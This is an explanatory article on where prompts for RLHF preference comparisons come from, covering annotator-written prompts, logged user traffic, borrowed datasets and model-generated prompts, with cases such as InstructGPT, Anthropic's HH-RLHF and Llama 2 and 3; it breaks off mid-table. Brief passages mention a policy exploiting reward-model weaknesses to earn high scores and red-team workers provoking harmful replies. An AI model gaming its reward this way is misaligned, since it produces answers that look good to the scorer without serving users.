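# Annotator-Written Prompts and Real User Traffic as Sources for Preference Comparisons

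## What is a preference prompt, and why does its source matter?

Developers train chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude partly on preference comparisons, which are judgments about which of two answers to the same prompt is better. A preference prompt is the text that both answers respond to, including any earlier turns of the conversation.

A preference prompt can be either authored or logged. An authored prompt is one that a developer pays someone to write in order to collect training data. A logged prompt comes from the records of a deployed system, where a user sent it for their own reasons. The paid workers are called annotators (or labelers, contractors or crowdworkers in some papers), and they may also write example answers or compare answers.

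Comparisons suit tasks that have no single right answer. Readers can't check a poem as they would a sum, but most can say which of two poems they prefer. In *Lecture 8* of a course on training from human feedback, Lambert stresses that picking the better answer is much easier than writing one. When answers can be checked, as in much of mathematics and programming, developers often skip preference training and reward correct results directly. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide, describes preference methods as good at shaping taste and poor at shaping correctness.

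### One comparison, followed through

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) is still the clearest public account of the process. It describes how OpenAI built InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. A 2026 statistical review, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, treats the same pipeline as standard. Ouyang and colleagues made up this prompt to illustrate what customers asked for: "List five ideas for how to regain enthusiasm for my career".

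Before any comparison takes place, the developer runs supervised fine-tuning. Annotators write good answers to a set of prompts, and a pretrained language model trains to imitate them. After that the model can produce passable answers of its own, so the developer has it answer the career prompt twice. Suppose one answer offers five slogans and the other five concrete steps, and an annotator picks the steps. The prompt, the preferred answer and the rejected answer now form one training example. (InstructGPT's annotators ranked between four and nine answers at a time, which gives between 6 and 36 pairs for each prompt.)

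Developers use many thousands of such examples to train a reward model, a second network that takes a prompt and an answer and outputs a single number as a score. The assistant, which the literature calls the policy, then writes an answer to a prompt, the reward model scores it in the annotator's place, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the policy to make high-scoring answers more likely. In practice, developers repeat this process with fresh comparisons and new reward models, as the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out.

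### The probability and the loss

To turn choices into scores, reward models rely on a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r_\theta(x, y_w) - r_\theta(x, y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_w$ is the answer that won the comparison and $y_l$ is the answer that lost. The sign $\succ$ means "is preferred to". The reward model, whose adjustable parameters are $\theta$, gives answer $y$ on prompt $x$ the score $r_\theta(x, y)$. The logistic function $\sigma$ turns any difference in scores into a probability. Equal scores give 50 percent, a lead of one point gives 73 percent and a lead of two gives 88 percent.

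Training looks for the $\theta$ that makes the annotators' actual choices as probable as possible. It does so by minimizing the pairwise loss, here as Le, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, write it:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \log \sigma\big(r_\theta(x_i, y_i^{+}) - r_\theta(x_i, y_i^{-})\big)$$

$N$ is the number of comparisons, $i$ indexes them, and $y_i^{+}$ and $y_i^{-}$ are the preferred and rejected answers in comparison $i$. A comparison adds 0.31 to the sum if the reward model scores the preferred answer one point higher than the rejected one, and 1.31 if it scores it one point lower.

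The loss depends only on differences between the scores of answers to the same prompt. Adding ten points to the score of every answer about careers would not change the loss, so the data don't determine whether a good career plan deserves a higher score than a good sonnet. A reward model learns from comparisons how to rank answers within a prompt, and it learns this from the prompts in its training data.

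The reinforcement learning stage has an objective of its own, which the policy $\pi$ should make as large as possible:

$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim D,\; y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\left[\, r_\theta(x, y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} \right]$$

The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ denotes an average over prompts $x$ from a collection $D$ and over the answers $y$ that the policy writes to them. The logarithm measures how far the policy has moved from a reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, usually the one produced by supervised fine-tuning, and $\beta$ sets how large the penalty is for moving. Without that penalty, the policy could drift toward odd answers that happen to score well.

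### Where prompts enter

This pipeline uses prompts in three stages, each requiring a different amount of human work. In supervised fine-tuning, people write an answer to every prompt. In the comparison stage, they choose between answers. The reinforcement learning stage requires no further human work because the reward model scores the answers. InstructGPT used both annotator-written and customer prompts for fine-tuning and comparisons, but only customer prompts, about 31,000 of them, for reinforcement learning.

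The last stage needs only prompts, so a developer can take them from an old dataset and discard the rest. *Rufus-Air* (2026), an open training recipe, does this with HH-RLHF, a collection of comparisons that Anthropic released in 2022. It keeps 75,815 prompts, does not train on the original answers or labels, and uses an openly available reward model to score the new policy's answers. However, it leaves prompts with complex instructions out of this stage because the reward model could not reliably check whether an answer met all the constraints.

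Some developers skip the separate reward model and use direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the policy directly on the comparisons, with $\beta \log(\pi / \pi_{\text{ref}})$ as an implicit score. In basic DPO, prompts enter training at only two stages, fine-tuning and comparisons, so the source of the comparison prompts affects the assistant directly.

### An average over prompts

The pairwise loss is an average, and an average depends on what goes into it. Sort the prompts into kinds, such as writing, factual questions and code, and let $p_k$ be the share of comparisons that belong to kind $k$. The loss then splits into

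$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \sum_k p_k \, \mathcal{L}_k(\theta)$$

where $\mathcal{L}_k$ is the average loss on prompts of kind $k$. A kind with 60 percent of the comparisons has 60 percent of the weight. A kind with 1 percent hardly moves the parameters, and for a kind that is absent the reward model has to extrapolate. With unlimited data and a flexible enough model the shares would not matter, since the model could fit every kind at once. Real datasets are finite, so the source of the prompts helps to decide where the reward model is accurate.

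A dataset's prompt distribution is the kinds of prompts it contains and the share of each. The deployment distribution is the distribution of prompts that the assistant receives in actual use. To see what happens when the two differ, suppose a reward model agrees with human judges on 65 percent of writing comparisons, 75 percent of factual ones and 70 percent of coding ones.

| Kind of prompt (invented figures) | Reward model accuracy | Share in training | Share in deployment |
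|---|---|---|---|
| Writing | 65% | 20% | 50% |
| Factual questions | 75% | 60% | 20% |
| Code | 70% | 20% | 30% |
| **Weighted accuracy** | | **72%** | **68.5%** |

The reward model's accuracy on the training mix is 0.2 × 65 + 0.6 × 75 + 0.2 × 70 = 72 percent. The same model's accuracy on the deployment mix is 0.5 × 65 + 0.2 × 75 + 0.3 × 70 = 68.5 percent. A developer who tests it only on held-out comparisons from the training collection will measure 72 percent and won't learn that accuracy is lower on the deployment mix.

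Actual reward models are more uneven than this. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) tested whether reward models could pick the one correct answer out of four, where guessing yields 25 percent. The best model on its list scored 98.4 percent when the wrong answers strayed from the question, 77.6 percent in mathematics and 66.3 percent when the prompt set a precise constraint, such as avoiding a certain letter. The model's overall score of 84.1 weights six domains equally, but few products have traffic divided evenly among those domains.

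The invented example holds the three accuracies fixed, but in real training they would change. If the developer collected more writing comparisons, the 65 would probably rise, though even that is uncertain. *Olmo 3* (2025), which describes an open model, reports that scores on code benchmarks fell when the share of code prompts in the preference data was raised. That result comes from a finished assistant trained with DPO, not a reward model, but it suggests that accuracy can't be inferred directly from the shares.

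In *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models*, LeVine, Pikus and colleagues (2023) took a reward model trained on English summaries and translated parts of its test into French, Spanish and German. Its accuracy was 72.3 percent with both prompts and answers in English, 70.3 percent with only the prompts translated, and 65.7 percent with only the answers translated. By this measure, unfamiliar prompts do little harm on their own. In real use, though, unfamiliar prompts usually lead to unfamiliar answers. If a user asks for a sonnet, for example, a reward model trained mostly on factual questions has to judge a kind of answer it has rarely seen.

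Le and colleagues trained reward models on one preference dataset and tested them on others. Two of their datasets have different prompt sources. HelpSteer3, from the chip maker NVIDIA, uses prompts logged from real users, while Anthropic's helpfulness data uses prompts written by annotators. On held-out HelpSteer3 comparisons, a reward model trained on HelpSteer3 scored 79.3 percent and one trained on Anthropic's data scored 67.8. On held-out Anthropic comparisons, the model trained on Anthropic's data scored 72.6 percent and the one trained on HelpSteer3 scored 61.0. In both tests, the model trained on the other dataset scored about 11.6 points lower, which suggests that a match between training and test data matters more than which prompt source is used. It is unclear how much of the gap comes from the prompts, because the datasets also differ in other ways. Preferred answers average 389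 tokens (word pieces) in HelpSteer3 and 56 in Anthropic's data, and the labeling rules differ. Le and colleagues say that their experiments cannot separate these causes.

Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023), in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, recommend a distribution of examples similar to the deployment distribution but with more that the reward model finds difficult. They add that the conversations developers actually collect may not match any particular distribution well.

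### Writer, judge and answering model

"Real user data" can mean that users wrote the prompts, that users chose between the answers, or both. Every comparison involves three separate choices: who writes the prompt, who judges the answers, and which model produces them.

In *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), the prompts, answers and judgments came from separate sources. Chatbot users had written the prompts, 17 language models supplied the answers (two different models for each prompt), and three to five paid annotators judged each pair. InstructGPT's comparisons also combined mostly customer prompts with paid judges, who had to guess what a stranger had wanted, but the answers came from OpenAI's own models. When ChatGPT shows a user two answers side by side and asks for a choice, the same person writes the prompt and judges the answers. *Rufus-Air* combines prompts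 from 2022, answers from a 2026 policy and a machine judge.

If a dataset of logged prompts yields a better assistant, the reason may be that its answers came from stronger models or its judges were more careful, rather than the prompts themselves. In *AIR*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2025) criticize earlier research for not separating these factors, and they varied one component at a time. Better scoring of answers added 1.78 points to an average over six benchmarks, better selection of prompts added 1.07, and better pairing of answers added 2.46. Prompt selection added the least, but the experiment does not settle how much the source of prompts matters, because it did not compare authored with logged prompts. They selected prompts from existing public collections by how much the scores of different models' answers varied, and used language models as judges.

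Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024), in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, name two of the things that can change. In a prompt shift, the test prompts differ from the training prompts. In a response shift, the prompts come from the same distribution but the answers come from a different one, for instance because a newer model wrote them. A response shift can happen to any developer who keeps the same prompts and updates the policy.

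Logged prompts come from people who wanted something from a chatbot, while authored prompts are what annotators thought of on assignment. A developer can request authored prompts by topic, language or difficulty but has to pay annotators to write them. Logged prompts cost little to obtain but more to filter, and the developer can't choose what users send. Users also put private matters into their prompts, which raises questions of consent that a paid writing task mostly avoids. A developer without users has no logs of its own, although open chat logs (published collections of other people's conversations with chatbots) can partly fill the gap.

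## How do annotators write prompts for comparisons?

Developers can collect annotator-written prompts and comparisons in one session. In live writing, an annotator types a message to a model, sees two answers, picks the better one and continues the conversation from there.

Anthropic's 2022 instructions to annotators included the example of a family that has a cat and has just got a dog. Suppose an annotator asks how to help the two get along. One answer links to a website the model made up, and the other advises introducing the animals slowly. The annotator picks the second answer, which stays in the conversation while the first disappears. The annotator then asks what to do if the cat hisses, and two new answers appear.

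Each choice yields one comparison, and the prompt grows as the conversation goes on. If $m_t$ is the annotator's message at turn $t$ and $y_t^{+}$ is the answer the annotator picked, the prompts are

$$x_1 = m_1, \qquad x_{t+1} = (x_t,\; y_t^{+},\; m_{t+1})$$

From the second turn onward, the annotator writes only part of the prompt. A model wrote the rest, and the conversation might have gone differently with another model.

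### Anthropic's helpful and harmless dataset

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) used live writing to build the collection Anthropic released as HH-RLHF. The researchers asked workers to request help with any task that can be done in text, such as answering a question, editing a document or talking through a decision. They mostly let the workers decide what "helpful" meant, hoping that varied data from many people would be as useful as a smaller set with closer checks. A conversation typically produced about four comparisons. Workers also marked how strongly they preferred an answer, and the researchers dropped the comparisons with the weakest preferences.

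In a separate task, called red teaming, workers tried to provoke harmful replies and picked the more harmful of the two. The chosen reply became part of the next prompt, so these conversations tended to grow more harmful. Bai and colleagues believe this made it harder to train a model that was both helpful and harmless. They advise other developers to have workers mostly pick the better reply, even when the subject is harm.

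The researchers first recruited US workers with the "Masters" qualification on Mechanical Turk (MTurk), Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks. They conjectured that people who write well and hold interesting conversations also judge answers well, so they vetted workers by reading their conversations rather than scoring their choices. They reviewed only the roughly 20 workers who had produced about 80 percent of the early data, looking mainly at how sophisticated and varied their dialogues were. The workers they kept joined a select group of around 30, roughly half of whom came from Upwork, a freelance platform.

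One of the researchers' own results counts against the conjecture. When they had workers review each other's conversations, workers' performance as reviewers matched poorly with the researchers' opinion of the conversations those workers wrote. The review scores were noisy, so the mismatch doesn't settle whether good writers make good judges.

Pay also affected the work. Upwork workers earned an hourly rate, which made it easier to encourage careful conversations. MTurk workers earned a fee per task, worked faster and supplied about 80 percent of the datasets. This figure is separate from the share for the 20 early workers.

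The data arrived in three batches, each with better models answering:

| Batch | Source of the answers | Helpfulness comparisons | Red-teaming comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | A language model trained to act as if it had just read sample dialogues with a good assistant | 44,000 | 42,000 |
| Rejection sampling | The same kind of model, usually with 16 candidate answers and a reward model to pick the best | 52,000 | 2,000 |
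| Online | Models trained with reinforcement learning and replaced about once a week for five weeks | 22,000 | 0 |

The reward model for the second batch was trained on the first batch. The online batch was meant to address a problem that appears as assistants improve. A reward model that has seen few excellent answers has trouble telling them apart, but it can learn to do so from fresh comparisons between better answers. Workers preferred the assistants trained with the online data. Bai and colleagues also ran a comparison with datasets of equal size, to check that the gain didn't come from quantity alone. But they warn that their workers probably got better during the project, which makes the benefit of the weekly updates harder to isolate.

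The researchers generally discouraged repetition, and they also suggest that workers who had done the task many times may have moved toward more esoteric conversations. They did not measure this, but rough arithmetic makes it plausible. If 20 people wrote 80 percent of the 44,000 helpfulness comparisons in the base batch, with four comparisons per conversation, each had to think up about 440 conversations.

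Partway through, the researchers sent the select workers a list of ideas over Slack. The ideas included asking for a summary in exactly two bullet points, pasting in a Wikipedia article and asking questions about it, and asking the model whether it had a family. The list also suggested having the model turn an angry email full of curses into a friendly one, so that the data would better separate harmful requests from those that merely look bad. A developer can use such a list to fill gaps within days, but the resulting prompts partly reflect what the researchers wanted to see.

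### Llama 2 and Llama 3

Meta used live writing on a much larger scale. In *Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023), annotators first wrote a prompt and then chose between two answers from two variants of the model, with varying temperature (a setting that controls how random the output is). They also rated the chosen answer as "significantly better", "better", "slightly better" or "negligibly better/unsure". Meta chose pairs over longer rankings mainly to get the widest variety of prompts. An annotator who ranks nine answers to one prompt, as some of InstructGPT's did, has less time to write new prompts.

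Meta collected the comparisons in 14 weekly batches that grew from 5,561 to 249,356, for a total of 1,418,091. It collected them weekly because each new version of the assistant wrote kinds of answers that the reward model had not seen, and Touvron and colleagues note that a reward model's accuracy can fall quickly on such answers. So before each new round of tuning, they gathered comparisons between answers from the latest versions.

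Touvron and colleagues also had annotators start with relatively simple prompts, then move to more complex ones and to skills the model lacked. They cite the lower reward model scores of answers to later batches as evidence that the prompts got harder. Scores for different prompts are hard to compare because the pairwise loss constrains only the differences between answers to the same prompt. But they also found that their reward models broadly agreed with human ratings of single answers on a seven-point scale, so the falling scores are still some evidence of harder prompts.

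The average example, including earlier turns, grew from 547 tokens in the first batch to 1,008 in the last. Longer answers probably account for more of this growth than extra turns do, since the average answer grew from 159 tokens to 259 while the average number of turns per conversation went from 4.4 to 4.3. Touvron and colleagues instead attribute the growth to a deliberate increase in multi-turn conversations.

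As the model improved over the 14 batches, the share of pairs that annotators rated as nearly equal rose sharply, and the share with a clear winner fell. Close pairs are harder for a reward model to predict. On held-out helpfulness comparisons, Meta's helpfulness reward model matched the annotator's choice 80.7 percent of the time when the annotator had called one answer significantly better. When the difference was negligible or the annotator was unsure, it matched 54.7 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. A developer whose model already handles easy prompts well therefore has a reason to ask for harder ones, where the two answers are more likely to differ.

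Meta kept the procedure for Llama 3 (2024) but aimed the prompts more closely at the model's weaknesses. It trained the assistant in six rounds, and as the model improved after each round, annotators wrote more complex prompts in the areas where it lagged. In mathematics, Meta listed skills and asked people to write prompts for the skills where the model was weak. For tool use, such as running code or searching the web, annotators started with single requests, then moved to conversations and finally to tasks with several steps. Annotators also wrote standing instructions for the assistant, such as to plan meals for a busy family, and then tested in conversation whether it kept following them.

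About 82 percent of the Llama 3 comparisons fell under general English. Coding made up 7 percent, reasoning and tools 6 percent, and other languages 5 percent. After choosing an answer, annotators could improve it, which gave some prompts three ranked answers: edited, chosen and rejected. Meta trained only on pairs where the annotator rated the chosen answer better or significantly better than the rejected one.

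Harder prompts fit Casper and colleagues' advice to add difficult examples, but writing prompts live does not make the other prompts resemble what users send. Meta could raise the share of code from 7 percent to 20 percent by asking its annotators for more, but it would need another source of information to know whether 20 percent was the right share.

### What live writing buys and what it costs

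When annotators write prompts live, the developer gets new prompts every week, in conversations with the model it is currently training. An old log can supply opening questions, but its later turns respond to an earlier model's answers. Because the annotators wrote the questions themselves, they also know what the questions meant when they judge the answers. The prompts remain useful after the comparisons are out of date. Meta reused its growing collection of prompts to train successive versions of its assistant.

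Commissioned prompts also simplify rights, because a developer can settle ownership and publication in its contracts with annotators. *Decoding Alignment* (Chalkidis, 2025) surveyed six model families and found that only Anthropic had released its preference data, all of it from live writing. However, contracts with annotators don't settle the rights to text that belongs to someone else, such as a news article or forum post that an annotator pastes in, as Anthropic's list of ideas encouraged.

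Labor is the most obvious cost. Bai and colleagues tried to pay well above California's minimum wage and raised the rate per task when slower models made conversations take longer. A developer that updates its model every week has to keep paying for new comparisons.

Quality is also hard to check when workers write their own prompts. In ordinary labeling, researchers give every worker the same small set of items with agreed answers, then check how often workers match those answers and each other. In live writing, every conversation is different, so workers share no items unless the researchers organize a second round of review. Bai and colleagues tried this and found that agreement was a poor guide to quality. Choosing between answers became harder as conversations became more sophisticated, so workers who often raised difficult topics tended to get lower agreement scores. A developer who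 dismissed workers for low agreement might lose the people who write the most demanding prompts.

A small group of writers also has a limited range of experience. Of the 28 select workers who answered Anthropic's demographic survey, 25 were under 45, none was 55 or older, and 20 had at least a college degree. Such a group may seldom think to ask about a pension or a grandchild's school, and a developer can request only topics it knows are missing. Annotators also may not need the answers to their own questions. Someone who is paid to ask about a cat and a dog can judge whether the advice sounds sensible, but may own neither animal and so never find out whether it worked.

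### What developers have disclosed since

Most of the public detail about how annotators write prompts dates from 2022 to 2024. Chalkidis searched the documentation of GPT, Claude, Gemini, Llama, Gemma and Qwen models, up to GPT-5 in August 2025, for answers to ten questions about preference data, including how developers select prompts. Chalkidis calls prompt selection under-documented overall and found nothing further on it from OpenAI after InstructGPT, or from Anthropic after the 2022 paper. Google wrote only that its prompts for Gemini 1.5 aimed to cover safety policies and use cases. For Llama 4, Meta mentioned human-generated data from vendors, and classifiers that help select good prompts, but described no procedure like the one for Llama 2.

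The survey probably misses some details, since it has no entry on prompt selection for Llama 3, even though Meta described how it made the prompts harder. Chalkidis offers other explanations for the decline in documentation besides trade secrecy: developers' reports now focus on reasoning and new capabilities, the methods may not have changed enough to be worth describing again, and feedback from AI models has replaced some of the human work. The lack of documentation is therefore weak evidence about whether annotators still write many prompts.

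In December 2025, Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models scored Anthropic's disclosures in its *Anthropic Transparency Report*. Anthropic confirmed that it gets human-generated data from internal teams and a variety of outside vendors, but said further details were proprietary. It received no points for disclosing its main sources of this data, the instructions it gives workers, how it pays them or where they live, though the assessors did find significant information on labor protections. They noted that Anthropic had once published instructions for this kind of work, but that outsiders can't tell whether they still apply. Anthropic's description of its contracted workers' tasks lists choosing between answers, evaluating safety and adversarial testing. It does not mention writing ordinary requests, which could mean that other people write them or only that the description is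 brief.

Tom's Guide's *Claude AI training leak reveals trusted and banned websites* describes a spreadsheet, reportedly from the data-labeling firm Surge AI, that was accidentally exposed in an open Google Drive folder. It listed websites that gig workers helping to train Claude were supposed to use or avoid, but it reveals little about how the workers chose what to ask.

Anthropic lists both paid workers and users as sources of training data. Its help page *How do you use personal data in model training* includes data that "our users or crowd workers provide" and, as a separate item, chats and coding sessions that users allow the company to use. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* for Claude Opus 5, dated July 23, 2026, says the training data included "prompts and preference data used during reinforcement learning", along with chats from users who had given permission or sent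 feedback. Anthropic adds that it may also use data from employees' work with internal models, which would be logged prompts from paid staff. The summary does not mention annotators, though their work could fall under the private datasets that Anthropic says it obtains from third parties. Neither document gives proportions for these sources, so readers cannot tell whether the prompts used in reinforcement learning came mostly from paid writers, users or other models.

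## Where do prompts come from before a product has users?

Until a developer has users, a period engineers call a cold start, it has to get prompts from annotators, other people's datasets, staff, invited testers or language models. Each source involves a guess about who the users will be and what they will ask. The developer can check some of these guesses before launch, but others only afterward.

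### How OpenAI started InstructGPT

OpenAI had a cold start even though customers were already using GPT-3, its earlier model, through an API (an interface that lets other software send text to a model). GPT-3 had learned to continue text and followed instructions poorly, so people mostly gave it text to continue. Ouyang and colleagues illustrate this traffic with a list headed "Baby name ideas for a boy", with two names filled in and the third left blank. Someone using an assistant would ask for names instead. Such requests were rare in GPT-3's traffic, so the researchers asked annotators to write some.

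The annotators wrote three kinds of prompts. Plain prompts could be about any task, as long as the tasks varied. Few-shot prompts combined an instruction with several worked examples. User-based prompts were based on uses that people had described when applying to join the API's waitlist.

One few-shot template could produce several training examples. Suppose an annotator writes the instruction "Give the sentiment for a tweet" and adds five tweets, each labeled positive or negative. The researchers can put four of the labeled tweets in the prompt and train the model to label the fifth. Repeating this for each tweet gives five examples. In general, $K$ question-and-answer pairs give $K$ training examples, each with the other $K-1$ pairs in its prompt.

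This reuse of instructions makes the annotators' contribution look larger than it was. InstructGPT's fine-tuning set had 11,295 annotator-written prompts and 1,430 from customers, but many of the annotator-written ones shared an instruction. The reuse probably also explains why those prompts were long and their example answers short. The prompts averaged 437 tokens and the answers 38, compared with 153 and 88 for customer prompts. For example, a prompt might contain four labeled tweets and need only the answer "Positive".

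Only the user-based prompts drew on what future customers said they wanted. Applications can reveal business plans, so a separate annotator read a list of them and wrote vague, high-level tasks without applicant-specific details. A plan to write listings for a chain of pet shops, for instance, might become "write product descriptions". Annotators then wrote prompts for those tasks. This protected the applicants, but it also removed their wording and the material they would have pasted in. Another limitation is that people on a waitlist can describe only what they expect to do.

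OpenAI fine-tuned the first InstructGPT model on this data and released it in beta through the API in early 2021. Customers could now give instructions and get useful results, so they began to send the prompts the researchers had lacked. For most of the project, OpenAI took its prompts from customers who tried these early models on a test page called the Playground. Customers supplied 80 percent of the reward model's training prompts.

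One OpenAI experiment gives a rough idea of how well the annotators had predicted what customers would ask. The researchers fine-tuned one copy of GPT-3 on FLAN and another on T0, two large collections of academic language tasks phrased as instructions. They then used customers' prompts to compare each copy with a third, fine-tuned on InstructGPT's example answers. Annotators had written about 89 percent of the prompts for those answers. The FLAN copy won 29.8 percent of its comparisons with the third model, and the T0 copy won 26.8 percent. The annotators' prompts therefore seem to have been a better substitute for customer traffic than the academic tasks were, although the same team of annotators also wrote the answers that the winning model imitated.

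Ouyang and colleagues think the academic collections did badly partly because they favor tasks that are easy to score. Classification and question answering made up only about 18 percent of customers' use, while open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57 percent. OpenAI could measure these shares only after it had customer prompts to classify.

### Borrowing comparisons and logs

Meta trained early reward models for Llama 2 on seven open preference datasets while its annotators were still producing their first batches of comparisons. The datasets had about 1.5 million comparisons in total, more than two thirds of them from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer forums. This assumes that what people prefer in a forum answer or a summary is also what they prefer in a chat assistant's response.

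Touvron and colleagues saw no sign that the borrowed data made the reward models worse at judging Llama 2's answers (negative transfer). They kept some of it in the final training mix because it might help the reward models generalize and make their weaknesses harder for the policy to exploit.

The borrowed data may not have been enough without Meta's own. On helpfulness comparisons from Meta's annotators, two publicly available reward models scored 52.8 and 53.8 percent, barely above chance, while Meta's own helpfulness model scored 63.2 percent. The better of the two outside models, from the Open Assistant project, had scored 67.7 percent on Anthropic's helpfulness data. Both outside models were smaller than Meta's largest reward model, so the data may not explain the whole gap. Meta set aside 1,000 comparisons from every batch for testing, and a developer can run such a test long before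 launch. It shows whether borrowed comparisons predict the annotators' choices, but it doesn't show whether the annotators' prompts resemble what users will ask.

For supervised fine-tuning, Meta started with public instruction datasets but found that many third-party examples lacked variety and quality, especially for dialogue. It set aside millions of them, used 27,540 examples from its own vendors instead, and reports notably better results. None of these examples came from Meta's users.

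A developer can also use prompts from another product's logs. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) took 300,000 opening messages from WildChat, an open log of conversations with chatbots that ran on OpenAI's models. It kept only non-toxic English messages and had a newer model write fresh answers under a written set of principles. For safety training, it added 183,000 prompts from two other collections.

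Borrowed logs contain real requests, but a developer who uses them is assuming that the new product will attract similar people with similar needs. Keeping only first messages also removes the corrections and complaints that people send after a bad answer. The developer can compare borrowed prompts with what its testers write, but it can't learn how well the borrowed prompts match its own users' requests until the product has users.

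### Asking staff and testers

Staff can supply prompts as soon as a model runs, but they know what it can do and may avoid asking for anything else. Invited testers are more like future users, if the developer invites the right people.

A survey before launch can show how people's queries differ from model-generated questions. *Beyond Benchmark Scores* (2026) compares the two for a system that answers questions from a fixed collection of documents. The questions a model generated from those documents were detailed and spread across the whole collection. People surveyed before deployment wrote short queries, often a single phrase, and asked repeatedly about the same few pages. A program that always returned the five most requested pages scored 0.545 on the survey queries and 0.233 on the generated ones.

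Nearly half of the survey queries needed either live information or a refusal. The generated questions couldn't reveal this need because the model wrote them from documents that contained the answers. A general assistant has a much wider range of uses, so its gaps could be larger or smaller.

Surveys can also mislead, because people may not know in advance what they will ask. One warning sign is that a second group of testers, recruited differently, makes different requests from the first. Even if the two groups make similar requests, both may miss the same kinds of requests.

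### Having models write the prompts

Language models can write prompts faster and more cheaply than people can. In *Self-Instruct*, Wang, Kordi and colleagues (2022) started from 175 tasks that they and their labmates had written. At each step they showed GPT-3 eight instructions, six written by people and two it had generated earlier, and had it write more. They kept a new instruction only if its overlap in wording with every existing one was below a set limit. They also dropped instructions with words such as "image" or "graph", because these tasks usually required something a text model could not handle.

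The process produced 52,445 instructions. One of the researchers checked a sample of 200 and found that 92 percent described a valid task, but only 58 percent of GPT-3's answers were correct. The incorrect answers matter less for preference training because a developer can reuse the prompts without the answers.

Fine-tuning GPT-3 on its own generated data raised its score on a benchmark of unfamiliar tasks from 6.8 to 39.9. An early InstructGPT model, developed with customer prompts and annotators, scored 40.8. The benchmark consisted of typical academic language tasks, so the scores are weak evidence of how well the generated prompts matched what customers wanted. Self-Instruct assumes that a model will extrapolate to everyone else's needs from examples supplied by a few members of a research group.

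*Magpie* (Xu, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) describes a way to generate prompts without starting examples. Chat models use special markers to show where each speaker's turn begins. The researchers gave Llama 3 only the marker that opens the user's turn. Because the model predicts what text comes next, it wrote a plausible user message. The researchers repeated this to collect 4 million prompts, which the model then answered. To make preference data, they had the model answer a prompt several times, scored the answers with a reward model, and labeled the highest-scoring answer as preferred and the lowest-scoring as rejected.

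More than half of the categorized Magpie prompts were requests for information, followed by creative writing, advice, planning and mathematics. A safety classifier marked less than 1 percent of the data as potentially harmful, so a developer who expects hostile users would need another source for the kinds of prompts those users write. An assistant fine-tuned on Magpie data did better on three benchmarks than assistants fine-tuned on other public datasets, including WildChat. The answers in those datasets also came from different models, so the result does not show that Magpie's prompts were better.

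Xu and colleagues suspect that Llama 3 retained some information about the kinds of instructions in its training data. If so, a developer that uses Magpie to generate prompts is relying on Meta's guess about what users will ask, which came at least partly from annotators.

### Controlling the mix with taxonomies and personas

Without guidance, models tend to write too many prompts of some kinds and too few of others. *TaP* (Jin, Shen and colleagues, 2025) controlled the mix with a taxonomy, a structured list of categories, using 724 subjects from China's official catalog of undergraduate programs. For each subject, a model listed types of question, refined their descriptions and wrote prompts. It then checked whether each prompt was complete, since a model may ask for a summary of an article without including the article. GPT-4 produced 27,715 prompts this way and DeepSeek-V2 produced 50,929,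 with nearly the same spread across disciplines.

That agreement shows that the catalog controlled the mix of prompts, but not that users' questions divide the way university subjects do. The prompts averaged 379 tokens, compared with 69 in an existing Chinese preference dataset with human judgments, and were much longer than the single phrases in the pre-launch survey.

Jin and colleagues also had a model check whether each prompt was feasible and rewrite those that weren't, such as prompts that required action in the real world. This makes sense when the aim is to collect good answers, but users ask for impossible things. One of the examples OpenAI wrote to resemble real InstructGPT traffic asked a model without web access to look up "cowboy" on Google. If a developer removes every such request, the assistant isn't trained to say what it can't do.

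Other researchers vary the imagined user instead of the subject by giving the model a persona, a description of a fictional person to follow when it writes. *DeepPersona* (2025) builds detailed personas from a tree of human attributes derived from real-world discourse. For *PersonaFactory* (2026), Doan, Yukhymenko and Schlag used 743,010 personas to rewrite existing conversations, some from WildChat and some generated, into about 1.24 million conversations in 85 languages. Each persona specifies habits such as capitalization, typing errors and use of emoji, because generated prompts otherwise tend to sound as if the same careful, wordy person wrote them all.

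The rewriting is meant to change the style of a message while keeping its request the same. A judge model classified 96.6 percent of the rewrites as preserving the original intent and 67.1 percent as adopting the persona's style. Under a stricter check, about three quarters of the messages kept exactly the same request. Some habits were hard to produce. Messages grew longer for personas who write at length but hardly shrank for those who write briefly.

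Personas make a dataset more varied, but the designers decide how common each kind of person is. Doan and colleagues chose occupations independently of region to avoid stereotypes such as Swiss watchmakers. That is a reasonable way to get variety, but there is little reason to expect occupation and region to be unrelated among a real product's users.

By 2026, developers routinely used language models to generate prompts. Lambert's *Synthetic Data & Distillation* lists writing new prompts from examples and modifying old ones among the standard uses of language models in training. Repeatedly training a model on its own unfiltered output can steadily narrow the data, but Lambert argues that developers can largely avoid this by mixing in human data, using several models, removing duplicates and filtering for quality. These measures help keep the data varied, but a varied dataset can still be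 a poor match for a product's users.

### Do simulated users resemble real ones?

A user simulator is a model that plays the user through a whole conversation, so it supplies follow-up messages as well as opening prompts. It is usually an ordinary assistant told to act like a user. Naous, Laban and colleagues (2025), in *Flipping the Dialogue*, instead used 343,951 WildChat conversations to train a model to write the user's messages, given the conversation so far and a GPT-4o summary of what the user wanted. They tested the model, UserLM-8b, mainly on PRISM, a separate collection of human conversations with chatbots.

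| Measure | Real users | UserLM-8b | GPT-4o acting as a user |
|---|---|---|---|
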